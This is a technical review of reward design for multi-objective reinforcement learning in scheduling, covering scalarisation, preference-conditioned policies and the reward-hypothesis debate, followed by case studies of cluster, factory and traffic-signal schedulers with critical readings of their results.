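For a single run, B C A D is the best order when w is between about 0.18 and 0.43. Two other orders, C B A D and B D A C, also score 1.5 at w = 1/4, although both have a higher F than B C A D and the same T. The small extra term breaks this tie in favour of B C A D. Roijers and colleagues cite a proof that every Pareto-optimal policy is the best one under this function for some weighting.

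The drawback is that the agent can no longer score each step separately and add up the results. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, the ideal is (3, 3), both weights are 0.5, and an agent receives rewards of (0, 3) and then (3, 0). Its total reward equals the ideal, which scores 0, but scoring the two steps separately and adding the scores gives −3.03.

The best action can also depend on past rewards. Suppose the score is the smaller of two totals, and the agent can choose between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it already has (3, 3), it should take (4, 4), for a score of 7 instead of 3. If it has (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), for a score of 5 instead of 4. Its state must therefore include the totals so far, which makes the problem larger.

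With those totals in the state, ESR becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that SER is harder to train, because sampled runs do not directly give an unbiased estimate of how changing the policy would affect u(E[G]). For example, the runs A B C D and D B A C each have a cost of 2.25, and neither number is enough to tell that mixing the two would help.

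### One agent for many weightings

All these methods assume that someone can choose the weights before training. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that has to balance delays against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily and training a new policy every day would take too long. In other cases, people find it hard to state weights at all and can more easily choose from a set of real alternatives.

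One solution is to give the weights to the agent as an input. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the value of action a in state s as

Q(s, a, w) = E[w · G | s, a],

where w · G is the weighted sum of the returns. During training, the program keeps changing w, so the network learns how the best action depends on it. Afterwards, a user can set w like a dial. According to *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026), this avoids the waste of having separate agents learn similar behaviour.

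Such methods go back to at least 2019, according to *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and researchers have since applied them to physical control. The network in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) encodes the weights and the traffic situation separately, then combines them and predicts a separate return for each objective. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) uses weights to steer a humanoid robot.

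*One Policy, Many Styles* uses two measures to evaluate such an agent. Expected utility is the average score over randomly chosen weights. Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes that the agent's policies match or beat, measured from a poor reference point. With the worst values of F and T (47 and 15) as the reference, the three Pareto-optimal orders have a hypervolume of 76, which falls to 71 without B C A D. Removing B C A D doesn't change the expected utility under weighted sums, because no weighting selects it.

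Training can also cover the weights unevenly. Hindsight relabelling treats a finished run as if the user had asked for whatever trade-off the agent achieved. *On Preference Coverage Collapse* describes a simulated hopping robot that falls over within a few dozen steps. Relabelling replaces every weighting requested in that run with the narrow trade-off the robot achieved before falling, so the agent gets little practice with the others.

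The jump at λ = 1/4 makes an agent of this kind hard to steer, since a small error near that point leads to the opposite schedule. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) proves that a smoothed Tchebycheff function avoids this jump under mild conditions, in problems small enough to write out as tables. Each weighting then has exactly one best set of average returns, which changes gradually with the weights. The ordinary Tchebycheff function has a similar effect on the four jobs under SER. The best policy uses D B A C on a share (1 − w)/(1 + 2w) of days and A B C D on the rest, so the share of D B A C days falls from 57% at w = 0.2 to 50% at w = 0.25 and 44% at w = 0.3.

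Hengel and colleagues instead train a separate policy for each objective. In their simulated factory, machines bid for tasks, and each machine's bid is a weighted sum of the energy policy's bid and the lateness policy's bid. A manager can change the weights during production without retraining. Moving all the weight from lateness to energy cut average energy use from 2,350 to 1,919 and raised mean lateness from 5.8 to 66.4.

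With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the combined bids did about as well as an agent trained directly on the weighted reward. Mean lateness was 10.5 for the bids and 8 for the agent, and energy use was 2,234 and 2,256. Neither method gained much over serving tasks in random order, which gave a mean lateness of 12.8 and energy use of 2,248. The bids with all the weight on energy were not Pareto-optimal, because a simple rule that minimises energy did better on both objectives, using 1,818 units with a mean lateness of 61.1.

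GX-Chen and colleagues consider what to do when the right reward function is uncertain. Their method draws a reward function at random, samples several actions from the policy, and scores the set by its best action. If m reward functions are equally likely and each rewards a different action, the optimal policy chooses each of those actions with probability 1/m. The method suits a system that can offer its user several answers, but a machine that can start only one job gains nothing from the alternatives.

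### Successor features

Successor features let an agent reuse old policies for new weights. The designer describes each step by a list of features φ, such as the increases in F and T, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, φ · w. For each stored policy π, the agent learns

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …],

the features it can expect to accumulate if it takes action a in state s and then follows π. As *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) explains, multiplying ψ by any weights w gives the policy's value under those weights, with no further training.

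Generalised policy improvement then combines the stored policies. In each state, the agent compares the results of taking each action and then following each stored policy, and takes the action with the best result. Suppose it has stored two policies, shortest first and earliest due date first, and the owner now cares only about total tardiness. The table shows the total tardiness of the whole run for each choice.

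| Served so far | Next job | Then shortest first | Then earliest due date first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | 11 | 12 |
| | B | 11 | 12 |
| | C | 12 | 15 |
| | D | **10** | **10** |
| D | A | 10 | 10 |
| | B | **8** | 10 |
| | C | 11 | 12 |
| D B | A | **8** | **8** |
| | C | 10 | 10 |

The agent serves the jobs in the order D, B, A, C, for a total tardiness of 8, the lowest possible. Shortest first gives 11, and earliest due date first gives 10. If the successor features are accurate, the combined policy is never worse than any of the stored policies, though it is not always optimal.

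The method handles only weighted sums of the features. Mertens and colleagues note that a non-linear score for each step can be added as another feature, but a non-linear score for the totals cannot, so the method cannot directly express a limit such as "total tardiness of at most 10". An extension called the option keyboard lets the agent change its weights from step to step. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) uses it to cover the possible weightings with fewer stored policies.

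### Is one scalar reward enough?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward, which is one number per step. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues went further, proposing that maximising such a reward is enough to account for intelligence. They said that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and that solving the general problem of maximising scalar reward also solves its special cases.

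In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that weighted sums miss some Pareto-optimal solutions and cannot express a strict ranking. They also reverse the argument about generality by pointing out that a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry. The first objection is correct about weighted sums, as B C A D shows, but Silver and colleagues did not limit designers to weighted sums of F and T. A reward that penalises each late job heavily and completion time lightly is also scalar, and it selects B C A D.

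Whether a scalar reward can express a given goal depends on what "express" means. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if the reward only has to make the desired policy optimal, one exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because agents rarely find the best policy on hard problems.

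They then prove that if any Markov reward (one that depends only on the current state and action) ranks policies the same way as a rule for combining expected returns, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Except in trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express constraints, strict rankings of the objectives, or the aim of maximising the worst of several returns.

This does not contradict the formula in *VSPO*, as the four jobs show. Suppose average tardiness ranks above average completion time, and compare these policies:

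- B C A D every day, with F = 37 and T = 10
- D B C A, with F = 45 and T = 10, but replaced by D B A C on a small share ε of days.

The second policy has an average tardiness of 10 − 2ε, so it ranks higher however small ε is. The cost F + αT gives the same order only if α is greater than (8 − 3ε)/(2ε), which is about 400 for ε = 0.01 and 4,000 for ε = 0.001. The best policy has the lowest cost for any α above 3, but no α ranks all policies correctly.

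Abel and colleagues' *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) also proves that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks, and gives efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists. In some of these tasks, the right action in one state depends on the choice made in another. Suppose the workshop must start with steel in the morning and aluminium in the afternoon, or the other way round. If both routines are optimal under a Markov reward, starting with steel is optimal in the morning and also in the afternoon, so the reward also makes it optimal to start with steel both times, which the task forbids. A Markov reward can express the task if the state includes the morning's choice.

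Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent, if the discount factor may vary from step to step. The preferences have to satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: any two prospects can be compared, even if the verdict is indifference.
- Transitivity: preferences do not go round in circles.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not reverse the preference between them.
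- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

They show that constraints on averages can violate independence and continuity, and the four jobs give an example of each. Suppose the owner wants the lowest average F with an average T of at most 10. B C A D is better than A B C D because A B C D breaks the limit. Now suppose the owner uses D B A C on half of all days and one of these two on the other half. The mixture with A B C D gives F = 37.5 and T = 9.5, and the mixture with B C A D gives F = 39.5 and T = 9. Both meet the limit, so the mixture with A B C D is better because its F is lower. This reversal violates independence.

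The owner's preferences violate continuity. The owner prefers B C A D to D B A C, and D B A C to A B C D, so continuity requires some gamble between B C A D and A B C D to be exactly as good as D B A C. But if the gamble has any chance of A B C D, its average tardiness is above 10, which makes it worse than D B A C. Without that chance, it is just B C A D, which is better.

ESR averages the scores of whole runs, so it satisfies the first four axioms whatever the scoring function is. Only the fifth can fail, and adding the running totals to the state fixes that. Scoring the average outcome with a non-linear function can violate independence, which no addition to the state can fix. A single reward can therefore express a limit on each day's tardiness but not, in general, a limit on average tardiness.

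A limit on average pollution or average waiting time is a common and sensible demand, even though it violates the independence axiom. It therefore seems better to treat independence as a condition that some goals meet than as a test of whether a goal is reasonable.

Vamplew and colleagues also make an independent practical argument. An agent that receives only the combined reward cannot separate out each objective's contribution. If the owner starts to care more about punctuality, that agent has to learn again from new rewards, while an agent that has kept separate estimates for each objective can recombine them immediately.

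## What schedulers learn under different rewards

The four-job example can be solved exactly, but on large problems it takes experiments to find out how much the reward changes what an agent learns. The experiments below come from computing clusters and simulated factories.

### Finishing jobs early or finishing them together

In *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*, Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019) trained Decima, a scheduler for Spark, which processes large amounts of data on many computers at once. A Spark job consists of stages, some of which have to wait for others, and each stage consists of tasks that can run in parallel on worker processes called executors. When executors become free, Decima picks a stage to run next and limits how many executors that stage's job may hold.

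Decima's main objective was a short average completion time, measured from each job's arrival. Its reward used the split of total completion time described earlier, with a penalty equal to the number of unfinished jobs times the elapsed time. Because jobs keep arriving, Decima minimises the average penalty per unit of time instead of the total. That average is the mean number of jobs in the system, which by Little's law equals the arrival rate times the average time a job spends there. The scheduler cannot affect the arrival rate, so reducing the mean number of jobs also reduces the average completion time.

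With this reward, Decima learned to finish small jobs quickly and to avoid giving large jobs more executors than they could use efficiently. When Mao and colleagues then trained it to minimise the makespan of a batch of jobs, it no longer prioritised finishing jobs early, and many of them finished together near the end.

Suppose there are two executors, three one-hour jobs and one three-hour job, and each job can use only one executor at a time.

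| Order | One-hour jobs finish at | Three-hour job finishes at | Total completion time | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short jobs first | 1, 1, 2 | 4 | **8** | 4 |
| Long job at once | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 9 | **3** |

Each order is the best possible for one of the objectives. Serving the short jobs first leaves one executor idle for the last two hours. Starting the long job immediately keeps both executors busy until the last two jobs finish together. Mao and colleagues similarly explain that Decima uses more of the cluster when many jobs stay unfinished, because it always has something to run.

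Mao and colleagues illustrate the contrast with plots of example schedules. The plots show that the policies differ in kind, but without a cross-evaluation they don't show how much each policy would lose on the other's objective. That loss may be small. In a test with ten database queries, the version of Decima trained for average completion time finished all ten in 30% less time than a shortest-job-first rule. The rule gave every executor to the shortest job, although some queries hardly speed up beyond a certain number of parallel tasks (about 20 for one query they measured). Shortest-job-first minimizes the sum of completion times on a single machine, but on a cluster it can waste enough capacity to do badly on both objectives.

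### One reward, several policies

Decima also learned different policies under the same reward when its simulator changed. Moving an executor to another job normally takes two or three seconds, because Spark has to start a new process. Decima kept executors on the same job where it could when the simulator included this delay, but switched them readily between jobs when Mao and colleagues removed it.

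How training runs ended also mattered. If a run always stops at the same time, the agent can put off a large job until then and avoid the penalty for any further delay. Suppose each training run lasts ten hours. A machine starts with a ten-hour job waiting, and a one-hour job arrives at the start and every two hours after that. The agent receives a penalty of 1 per hour for each unfinished job.

- If it never starts the long job, it pays 10 for that job and 1 for each of the five short ones, or 15 in total.
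- If it starts the long job at once, it pays 10 for that job and 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 30 for the short ones, or 40 in total.

The best policy for the training run ignores the long job. But in a workshop that stays open, ignoring the job incurs a penalty of 1 per hour forever, while starting it at once causes a queue that clears by hour 20.

Mao and colleagues found that agents trained on runs with a fixed end left some jobs waiting indefinitely. They solved this by giving each run the same chance of stopping at every moment, so the agent could not tell when the end was near. A constant chance of stopping affects expected return as discounting does, so very short runs would still encourage delay. They gradually lengthened the runs until the average one covered a few hundred job arrivals.

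Training on batches caused a similar problem. When all the jobs were present at the start, Decima learned to leave the large ones until last. When new jobs kept arriving, this policy starved the large ones. Above 65% load, it did worse than a carefully tuned rule that divides the executors among jobs according to job size.

Even the job arrival rate used in training had a large effect on completion time. On a test workload where a job arrived every 45 seconds on average, a Decima agent trained at that rate completed jobs in an average of 65.4 seconds. An agent trained with a job every 75 seconds averaged 104.8 seconds, and the tuned rule averaged 91.2. So if two agents differ in both training workload and reward, their performance gap may not be due to the reward alone.

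### Tardiness against setup time

*Adaptive Distributed Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning for the Dynamic Flexible Job Shop Scheduling* (Wu, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Glasgow, compares four reward functions for a simulated factory. The factory has five work centres with one to five machines each. In each run, 100 jobs of up to 15 types arrive at random, and some jobs skip some centres. An operation takes 1 to 99 units of time, switching a machine to another type of job takes 1 to 50, and machines occasionally break down.

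The two objectives are low tardiness and little setup time. Serving the most urgent job first often adds setup time by switching between job types, while grouping jobs of the same type can make an urgent one wait. Each work centre has its own agent, which chooses a dispatching rule for the waiting jobs, such as "shortest setup first" or "shortest setup plus processing time first". The agents are weight-conditioned, like those in the last section, and every training run uses new random weights for the two objectives.

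At each decision, the program estimates when every waiting job would finish in the order the agent has chosen. It does the same for a reference order, and the reward depends on the difference:

R = w₁ × (timeliness of the agent's order − timeliness of the reference order) + w₂ × (setup time of the reference order − setup time of the agent's order).

The four reward functions combine two ways of scoring timeliness with two kinds of reference. The *tardiness-only* score subtracts 1 for each hour a job is late and ignores early jobs. The *factor-10* score subtracts 10 for each hour a job is late and adds 1 for each hour it is early. Both scores are averages over the waiting jobs. The reference is either the jobs' current order in the queue or the order a benchmark rule would produce. The benchmark rule is shortest setup plus processing time for timeliness, and shortest setup for setup time.

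(The equations in the thesis define the scores in this way. The table that lists the four reward functions has the inequalities reversed, so that late jobs would score zero under the tardiness-only version. This looks like a misprint.)

#### What the factor of 10 adds

Wu calls the factor-10 score "shaped", but it is not potential-based shaping. It brings in another objective. Let E be the total number of hours by which jobs are early, T total tardiness, F total completion time and D the sum of the due dates. Total lateness is F − D, and it is also T − E, so E = D − F + T. Before averaging, the factor-10 score is therefore

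E − 10T = D − F − 9T.

The agent's order and the reference order contain the same jobs, so D cancels when the program subtracts one score from the other. This leaves a weighted sum in which an hour of tardiness counts nine times as much as an hour of completion time. In the four-job example, B C A D and D B C A both have a total tardiness of 10, but B C A D has a higher factor-10 score (−92 against −100) because its total completion time is eight hours lower. This reward therefore encourages the agent to finish jobs quickly even when none of them is at risk of being late.

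#### What the reference adds

At a single decision, the reference doesn't affect which rule earns the highest reward, because the program subtracts the same number whichever rule the agent picks. Over a whole run, however, the subtraction can change which policy is best, because it is generally not potential-based shaping. The agent's earlier choices affect which jobs are waiting later, and the agent gains from reaching situations in which the reference does badly.

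Wu describes the tardiness benchmark as aware of due dates, but the benchmark rule, shortest setup plus processing time, does not use them. A scheduler may therefore beat it easily on timeliness when due dates are tight and the urgent jobs are long.

The reward also differs from total tardiness because it counts every waiting job at each decision. If a job waits through five decisions, its expected lateness enters five rewards. Jobs in busy queues, where decisions are frequent, therefore count more than others.

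#### Results over 51 weightings

To test each version, Wu ran the scheduler with 51 weightings, raising the weight on tardiness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. Each weighting gives one pair of results, a mean tardiness and a total setup time. Three measures compare these pairs with an estimate of the Pareto front, and lower is better for all of them:

- Generational distance (GD) is the average distance from each result to the nearest point on the front.
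- Inverted generational distance (IGD) is the average distance from each point on the front to the nearest result.
- Spread measures how unevenly the results are distributed along the front.

A set of results can score well on GD but poorly on IGD. If all 51 results were the same point on the front, GD would be zero, but IGD would be high because most of the front would have no result nearby.

| Timeliness score | Reference | GD | IGD | Spread |
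|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 10 (Set 1) | Existing queue | 54.8 | 161.3 | 0.740 |
| Tardiness only (Set 2) | Existing queue | 80.6 | 58.5 | 0.966 |
| Factor 10 (Set 3) | Benchmark rules | 81.6 | 24.6 | 0.774 |
| Tardiness only (Set 4) | Benchmark rules | **22.4** | **5.3** | **0.727** |

The tardiness-only score with benchmark rules as the reference did best on all three measures. Compared with using the factor-10 score and the existing queue, changing only the score or only the reference improved coverage of the front but moved the average result further from it. Changing both improved all three measures, so the effect of each change depended on the other.

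Wu's account of these results is inconsistent. A passage about a plot of the results says that Set 4 "underperforms Set 3 in overall balance", but the later discussion of the three measures correctly ranks Set 4 first. That discussion also says that Set 2 came slightly closer to the front than Set 1, but Set 1 was closer, with a GD of 54.8 against 80.6. The first passage says that Set 1 has "broad coverage" of the possible trade-offs, but its IGD is by far the worst. Wu's explanations for why one reward beat another deserve little weight where the ranking they explain doesn't match the numbers.

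It is also unclear how many agents Wu trained. Wu writes that the test used "a fixed trained policy" and describes the reward of Set 1 as the one used throughout training. But a reward function doesn't affect the choices of a policy that has finished training, so all four sets would have had identical results if they had used the same policy on the same problems. Wu therefore probably trained a separate agent for each reward, unless the test problems differed.

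The thesis gives one figure per measure for each reward and doesn't show how much it would vary if training were repeated. The 51 weightings don't show this either, because they all test the same trained agents. The front may also be a problem, because nobody knows the true one for a factory of this size and it has to be estimated. If Wu built the estimate from the best results of all four sets, a set that supplied most of those results would almost certainly score well, because it would be compared mostly with its own results. The gap in IGD between 5.3 and 161.3 is large enough that I think some real difference is likely, but I would not rely on the order of the two middle sets.

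### What the agents attend to

Wu also used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to examine which of the agents' 43 inputs influenced their decisions. SHAP adapts an idea from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here, the inputs are the team members and the network's output is the winnings.

Suppose an agent bases its estimate for a dispatching rule on two inputs, queue length and the variability of setup times. The estimate is 10 when both inputs are at typical reference values, 16 when only queue length takes its actual value, 12 when only setup variability does, and 20 when both do.

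| Which input changes first | Added by queue length | Added by setup variability |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | 6 | 4 |
| Setup variability | 8 | 2 |
| Average | **7** | **3** |

The averages add up to 10, the whole difference between 10 and 20. With more inputs, the method averages over every order in which they could change. For input i, this gives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

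where N is the set of all inputs, the sum covers every subset S that does not contain i, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. Wu averages the absolute size of φ over many situations and ranks the inputs by the result.

The table shows the ranks of four inputs in work centres 0 to 4, first with all the weight on setup time and then with all of it on tardiness.

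| Input | Setup time only | Tardiness only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of waiting jobs | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Number of job types waiting | 1, 2, 4, 2, 2 | 5, 2, 5, 2, 2 |
| Variability of setup times | 4, 8, 5, 4, 4 | 18, 7, 16, 4, 4 |
| Time left to the nearest due date | 21, 20, 17, 17, 31 | 17, 5, 10, 7, 22 |

Some ranks change as expected when the agent is rewarded for low tardiness. The nearest due date matters more in every centre, and its average rank rises from 21 to 12, while the average rank of setup variability falls from 5 to 10. But the number of waiting jobs ranks first in four of the five centres under both rewards, and the number of job types stays near the top.

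Wu claims that setup-related inputs rank near the bottom under the tardiness-only reward because it gives the agent no incentive to consider setups. Yet setup variability ranks fourth in two centres and seventh in another. This makes sense because waiting for a machine to be set up can make jobs late, so an agent can learn to consider setup time even when the reward doesn't include it.

The ranks do not show what an agent does with an input. Two agents could both rely heavily on queue length, but when the queue is long, one might group similar jobs while the other serves the shortest job. Counting how often each agent chose each dispatching rule would show more about how their behaviour differs.

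#### Why the weights score zero

The agents also receive the weights of the two objectives as inputs, and these weights have SHAP scores of zero in every centre and under every weighting. This may mean that the agents ignore them. Wu interprets the setup weight's low score as a sign that the agent was rewarded for tardiness alone, but the tardiness weight also scores zero.

The more likely reason is that the weights never varied within an analysis. If an input always equals its reference value, replacing one with the other changes nothing, and the score is zero however much the network relies on that input. This happened in an earlier experiment in the thesis, where the number of job types in the system scored zero in every centre when the factory always had ten types, but above zero in all five centres when the number varied from 1 to 15.

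The number of machines in a work centre raises a similar doubt. It was the most important input in those earlier experiments but scores zero throughout the study of tardiness and setup time, although Wu says it varied from one to five during training. The SHAP analysis may therefore have used situations from only one factory layout, and the ranks might differ in another. A direct test of the weights would give the agent the same queue several times, changing only the weights, to see whether it picks a different rule.

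SHAP is also less reliable when inputs depend on one another. The standard version treats them as independent, so it can evaluate the network on combinations that never occur, such as an empty queue with a long waiting time. Wu acknowledges this and recommends comparing the inputs' ranks instead of their exact scores, which helps only if the error affects all the scores in roughly the same way.

### Objectives left out of the reward

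A factory usually has more goals than its scheduler is trained to achieve. *SLAB* (Zhang, Kannan and Zhang, 2026) presents a scheduler for factories that build room-sized modules for tower blocks. After casting, waterproofing or painting, a module has to wait 12 to 48 hours while the concrete cures, a leak test runs or the paint dries. The station can work on other modules in the meantime. As in the saw and sander example, the reward is minus the increase in a lower bound on the makespan. SLAB's bound includes these waits.

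SLAB trained on orders of 10 modules and then scheduled orders of up to 80. Zhang and colleagues also recorded tardiness, which was not part of the reward. They set each module's due date at 1.5 times the shortest time needed to make it without queuing. The table compares SLAB with the shortest-first rule. Times are average hours per order.

| Modules in the order | Makespan: SLAB | Makespan: shortest first | Total tardiness: SLAB | Total tardiness: shortest first | Late modules: SLAB | Late modules: shortest first |
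|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **210.9** | 216.0 | 1.0 | **0.2** | 0.14 | **0.04** |
| 20 | **254.5** | 265.1 | 104.2 | **61.3** | 4.12 | **3.70** |
| 30 | **310.4** | 324.9 | **685.6** | 784.9 | **15.00** | 17.45 |
| 50 | **412.5** | 449.0 | **3,732.0** | 4,712.9 | **37.38** | 41.88 |
| 80 | **566.8** | 620.3 | **12,836.3** | 15,436.4 | **66.42** | 70.28 |

SLAB had the shorter makespan at every order size. On orders of 20 modules, its makespan was 4% shorter, but its total tardiness was 70% higher. On orders of 80 modules, its total tardiness was 17% lower.

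The number of late modules probably explains the reversal. In an order of 20, most modules can be on time, so it matters which ones the factory finishes first, and SLAB's reward doesn't take due dates into account. In an order of 80, at least 66 modules are late under either scheduler. When nearly every module is late, total tardiness is roughly total completion time minus a constant, so a scheduler that moves work through the factory faster will usually reduce it.

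SLAB also had the shorter flow time in orders of 20, at 188.6 hours per module against 207.3, even though its modules were later. Zhang and colleagues measure flow time from a module's first operation, so a scheduler can reduce it by starting a module later, without finishing it any sooner. A manager who saw only makespan and flow time would have thought SLAB was better.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a factory scheduling small orders against due dates would need a tardiness term in the reward. For orders of 10 the difference is less than an hour in total, so the evidence for this comes mainly from the orders of 20. They did not train an agent with such a term, and it is uncertain how much the term would lengthen the makespan.

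Their reward also does not account for how often the plan changes. When something went wrong during an order of 50 modules, SLAB revised the rest of the schedule and made 563 changes on average, counting each operation that moved to another station and each start that moved by more than an hour. The dispatching rules, which had no reward, made over 900, so failing to account for stability is not unique to learned schedulers.

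An experiment with a conventional solver shows how much a missing term in the objective can matter. After a short breakdown in an order of 50 modules, the solver made 65 changes on average when it minimised makespan alone. With a penalty of half an hour for each change, it made about 7, and the makespan stayed within 0.1% of the original plan's. SLAB made about 400 changes after the same breakdowns. Limiting changes lengthened the makespan more when one of the compulsory waits doubled in length. The penalised solver then made about 30 changes and its makespan was 1.1% above the original plan's, while SLAB's was no longer than the original on average.

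Leaving an objective out of the reward does not always harm it much. In a simulation based on jobs from the company Alibaba, Mao and colleagues gave Decima executors with different amounts of memory. Its reward covered completion time but not wasted memory, and it often put small jobs on executors with more memory than they needed in order to finish them sooner. Its wasted memory was still within 4% to 13% of the level for a method designed to pack jobs tightly, and its average completion time was 52% lower. Small jobs occupy the oversized executors only briefly, so finishing them sooner happened to limit the wasted memory too.

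### What an agent is able to change

A reward can change an agent's behaviour only where the agent has a choice. In the semiconductor factory simulated in *Designing an adaptive production control system using reinforcement learning* (Kuhnle, Kaiser et al., 2020), the agent decides where to pick up the next order and which machine to take it to. It doesn't choose among the orders waiting there, because a fixed rule releases the one that has waited longest. The machines also process their queues in order of arrival.

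Kuhnle and colleagues name capacity use, delivery time, punctuality and the amount of stock as four common measures of a factory's performance. Their agent can influence all four by choosing where to send orders. But it can't take orders from a queue out of turn, so no reward for punctuality can teach it to process an urgent order first. The simulated orders are also all of the same type and have no priorities, so the agent can't be rewarded for serving important customers first. Setup times are part of the random processing times, so the agent can't save setup time by grouping similar orders. Kuhnle and colleagues used fixed rules to avoid effects unrelated to the agent's actions.

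Wu tested a change of this kind in a factory with breakdowns. One agent chose among eight dispatching rules, and another set the weights of a formula that scored each waiting job. Both aimed at low tardiness. Mean tardiness was 671.7 for the agent that chose among rules, barely below the 672.5 for shortest first, the best rule on the list. It was 653.7 for the agent with the formula. The agents in Wu's comparison of four rewards also chose from a list, which may have kept them from showing larger differences.

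### Limits of the comparisons

Most of these results come from simulations. Mao and colleagues trained Decima in a simulator but tested it on a real cluster with 25 worker machines, where it reduced average completion time on batches of jobs by 21% compared with the best tuned rule. Zhang and colleagues took the sequence of operations in their simulated factory from a Singapore government guidebook, and estimated the processing times and waits rather than measuring them in a real factory. If real stations were less busy than the simulated ones, more modules would be on time, and SLAB would probably start to do better on tardiness only at a larger order size.

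The studies also include few training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained one version of their agent three times with the same reward, and its average makespan for 80 modules ranged from 576.8 to 605.7 hours, a 5% difference from the random seed alone. Switching to another reward with the same best schedules changed the three-run average by only 1.7 hours, and halving the compulsory waits in the training orders reduced it by 22 hours. The tardiness figures for SLAB come from a single training run. Its lead on the largest orders is consistent with its much shorter flow times there, but its deficit on orders of 20 could be larger or smaller in another run.

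Rewards are harder to compare because the best training settings, such as the learning rate, may depend on the reward. Wu chose how often to update part of the network by testing three intervals in a simpler factory where tardiness was the only objective, then used the same interval when setup time was added. Keeping settings fixed makes it easier to attribute a difference to the reward, but could put some rewards at a disadvantage. Tuning the settings separately for each reward avoids this, but then the reward is no longer the only thing that differs.

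Apart from the reward function, the objective can also affect which version of the network is kept. Zhang and colleagues saved versions of the network during training and kept the one with the best makespan on a set of validation orders. If they trained the same network on tardiness but still selected by makespan, they could discard the version that was best at meeting due dates. A fair comparison would select each agent by the objective it was trained for, then score all of them on both objectives.

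## Traffic signals and other sequential decisions

Controlling a traffic signal is a scheduling problem in which the green light takes the place of the machine. Some road users go while others wait, and every change of lights wastes a few seconds, like setup time. *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton, 2020) compared 30 reward functions at one simulated junction while keeping the learning algorithm and the agent's inputs the same.

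### Thirty rewards for one junction

The junction is in Greater Manchester and has four arms, six incoming lanes and four pedestrian crossings. Sensors there supplied 3.5 months of data for calibrating the simulation. The agent chooses among three phases, which are sets of lights green together. One serves north-south traffic, one east-west traffic, and one stops all vehicles so that pedestrians can cross. Once a phase has lasted its minimum time, the agent decides every 0.6 seconds whether to extend it or change to another.

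The rewards fall into five groups:

| Group | Basic reward after each decision |
|---|---|
| Queue | −(queuing vehicles) − (waiting pedestrians) |
| Waiting time | −(a Στᵥ + b Στₚ) |
| Delay | −(a ΣΣ δ(1 − s/sₘₐₓ) + b Στₚ) |
| Speed | average of s/sₘₐₓ − min(Στₚ/τₘₐₓ, 1) |
| Throughput | a × (vehicles through) + b × (pedestrians across) |

τᵥ and τₚ are the waiting times of a vehicle and a pedestrian, s is a vehicle's speed, sₘₐₓ is the maximum allowed speed, δ is the 0.6-second time step, and τₘₐₓ is a target for the longest acceptable wait. The weights a and b add to 1. The double sum for delay covers every vehicle and time step, so a vehicle travelling at half the limit for ten seconds adds five seconds of delay but no waiting time.

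(The paper prints a plus sign before the pedestrian term of the speed reward, which would reward the agent for keeping pedestrians waiting. The trained agents served pedestrians quickly, so this is probably a misprint.)

The other versions square the queue lengths, use the change since the last decision, divide by the time since the last decision, or adjust for the level of demand. The waiting-time, delay and throughput rewards also come with three different weights for pedestrians, which brings the total to 30.

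Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton trained ten agents on each reward, each for 1,500 simulated half-hours, and kept the best one. They tested it in 100 runs at each of three demand levels: normal (1,714 vehicles an hour), peak (2,117) and over-saturated (2,400). The table gives average waiting times in seconds, for vehicles and then pedestrians, with equal weights.

| Reward or rule | Normal | Peak | Over-saturated |
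|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 7.9 / 16.5 | 10.7 / 17.7 | 19.8 / 17.9 |
| Speed, adjusted for demand | 8.2 / 15.4 | 10.9 / 15.6 | 17.9 / 15.0 |
| Waiting time | 7.8 / 41.1 | 14.7 / 110.3 | 28.8 / 228.5 |
| Delay | 6.4 / 849.5 | 8.6 / 849.5 | 14.4 / 849.5 |
| Throughput | 18.7 / 23.6 | 35.3 / 26.3 | 39.2 / 34.9 |
| Vehicle-actuated rule | 10.6 / 38.4 | 18.7 / 51.6 | 38.1 / 56.3 |

The vehicle-actuated rule, which is common in Britain, extends a green light while vehicles keep arriving.

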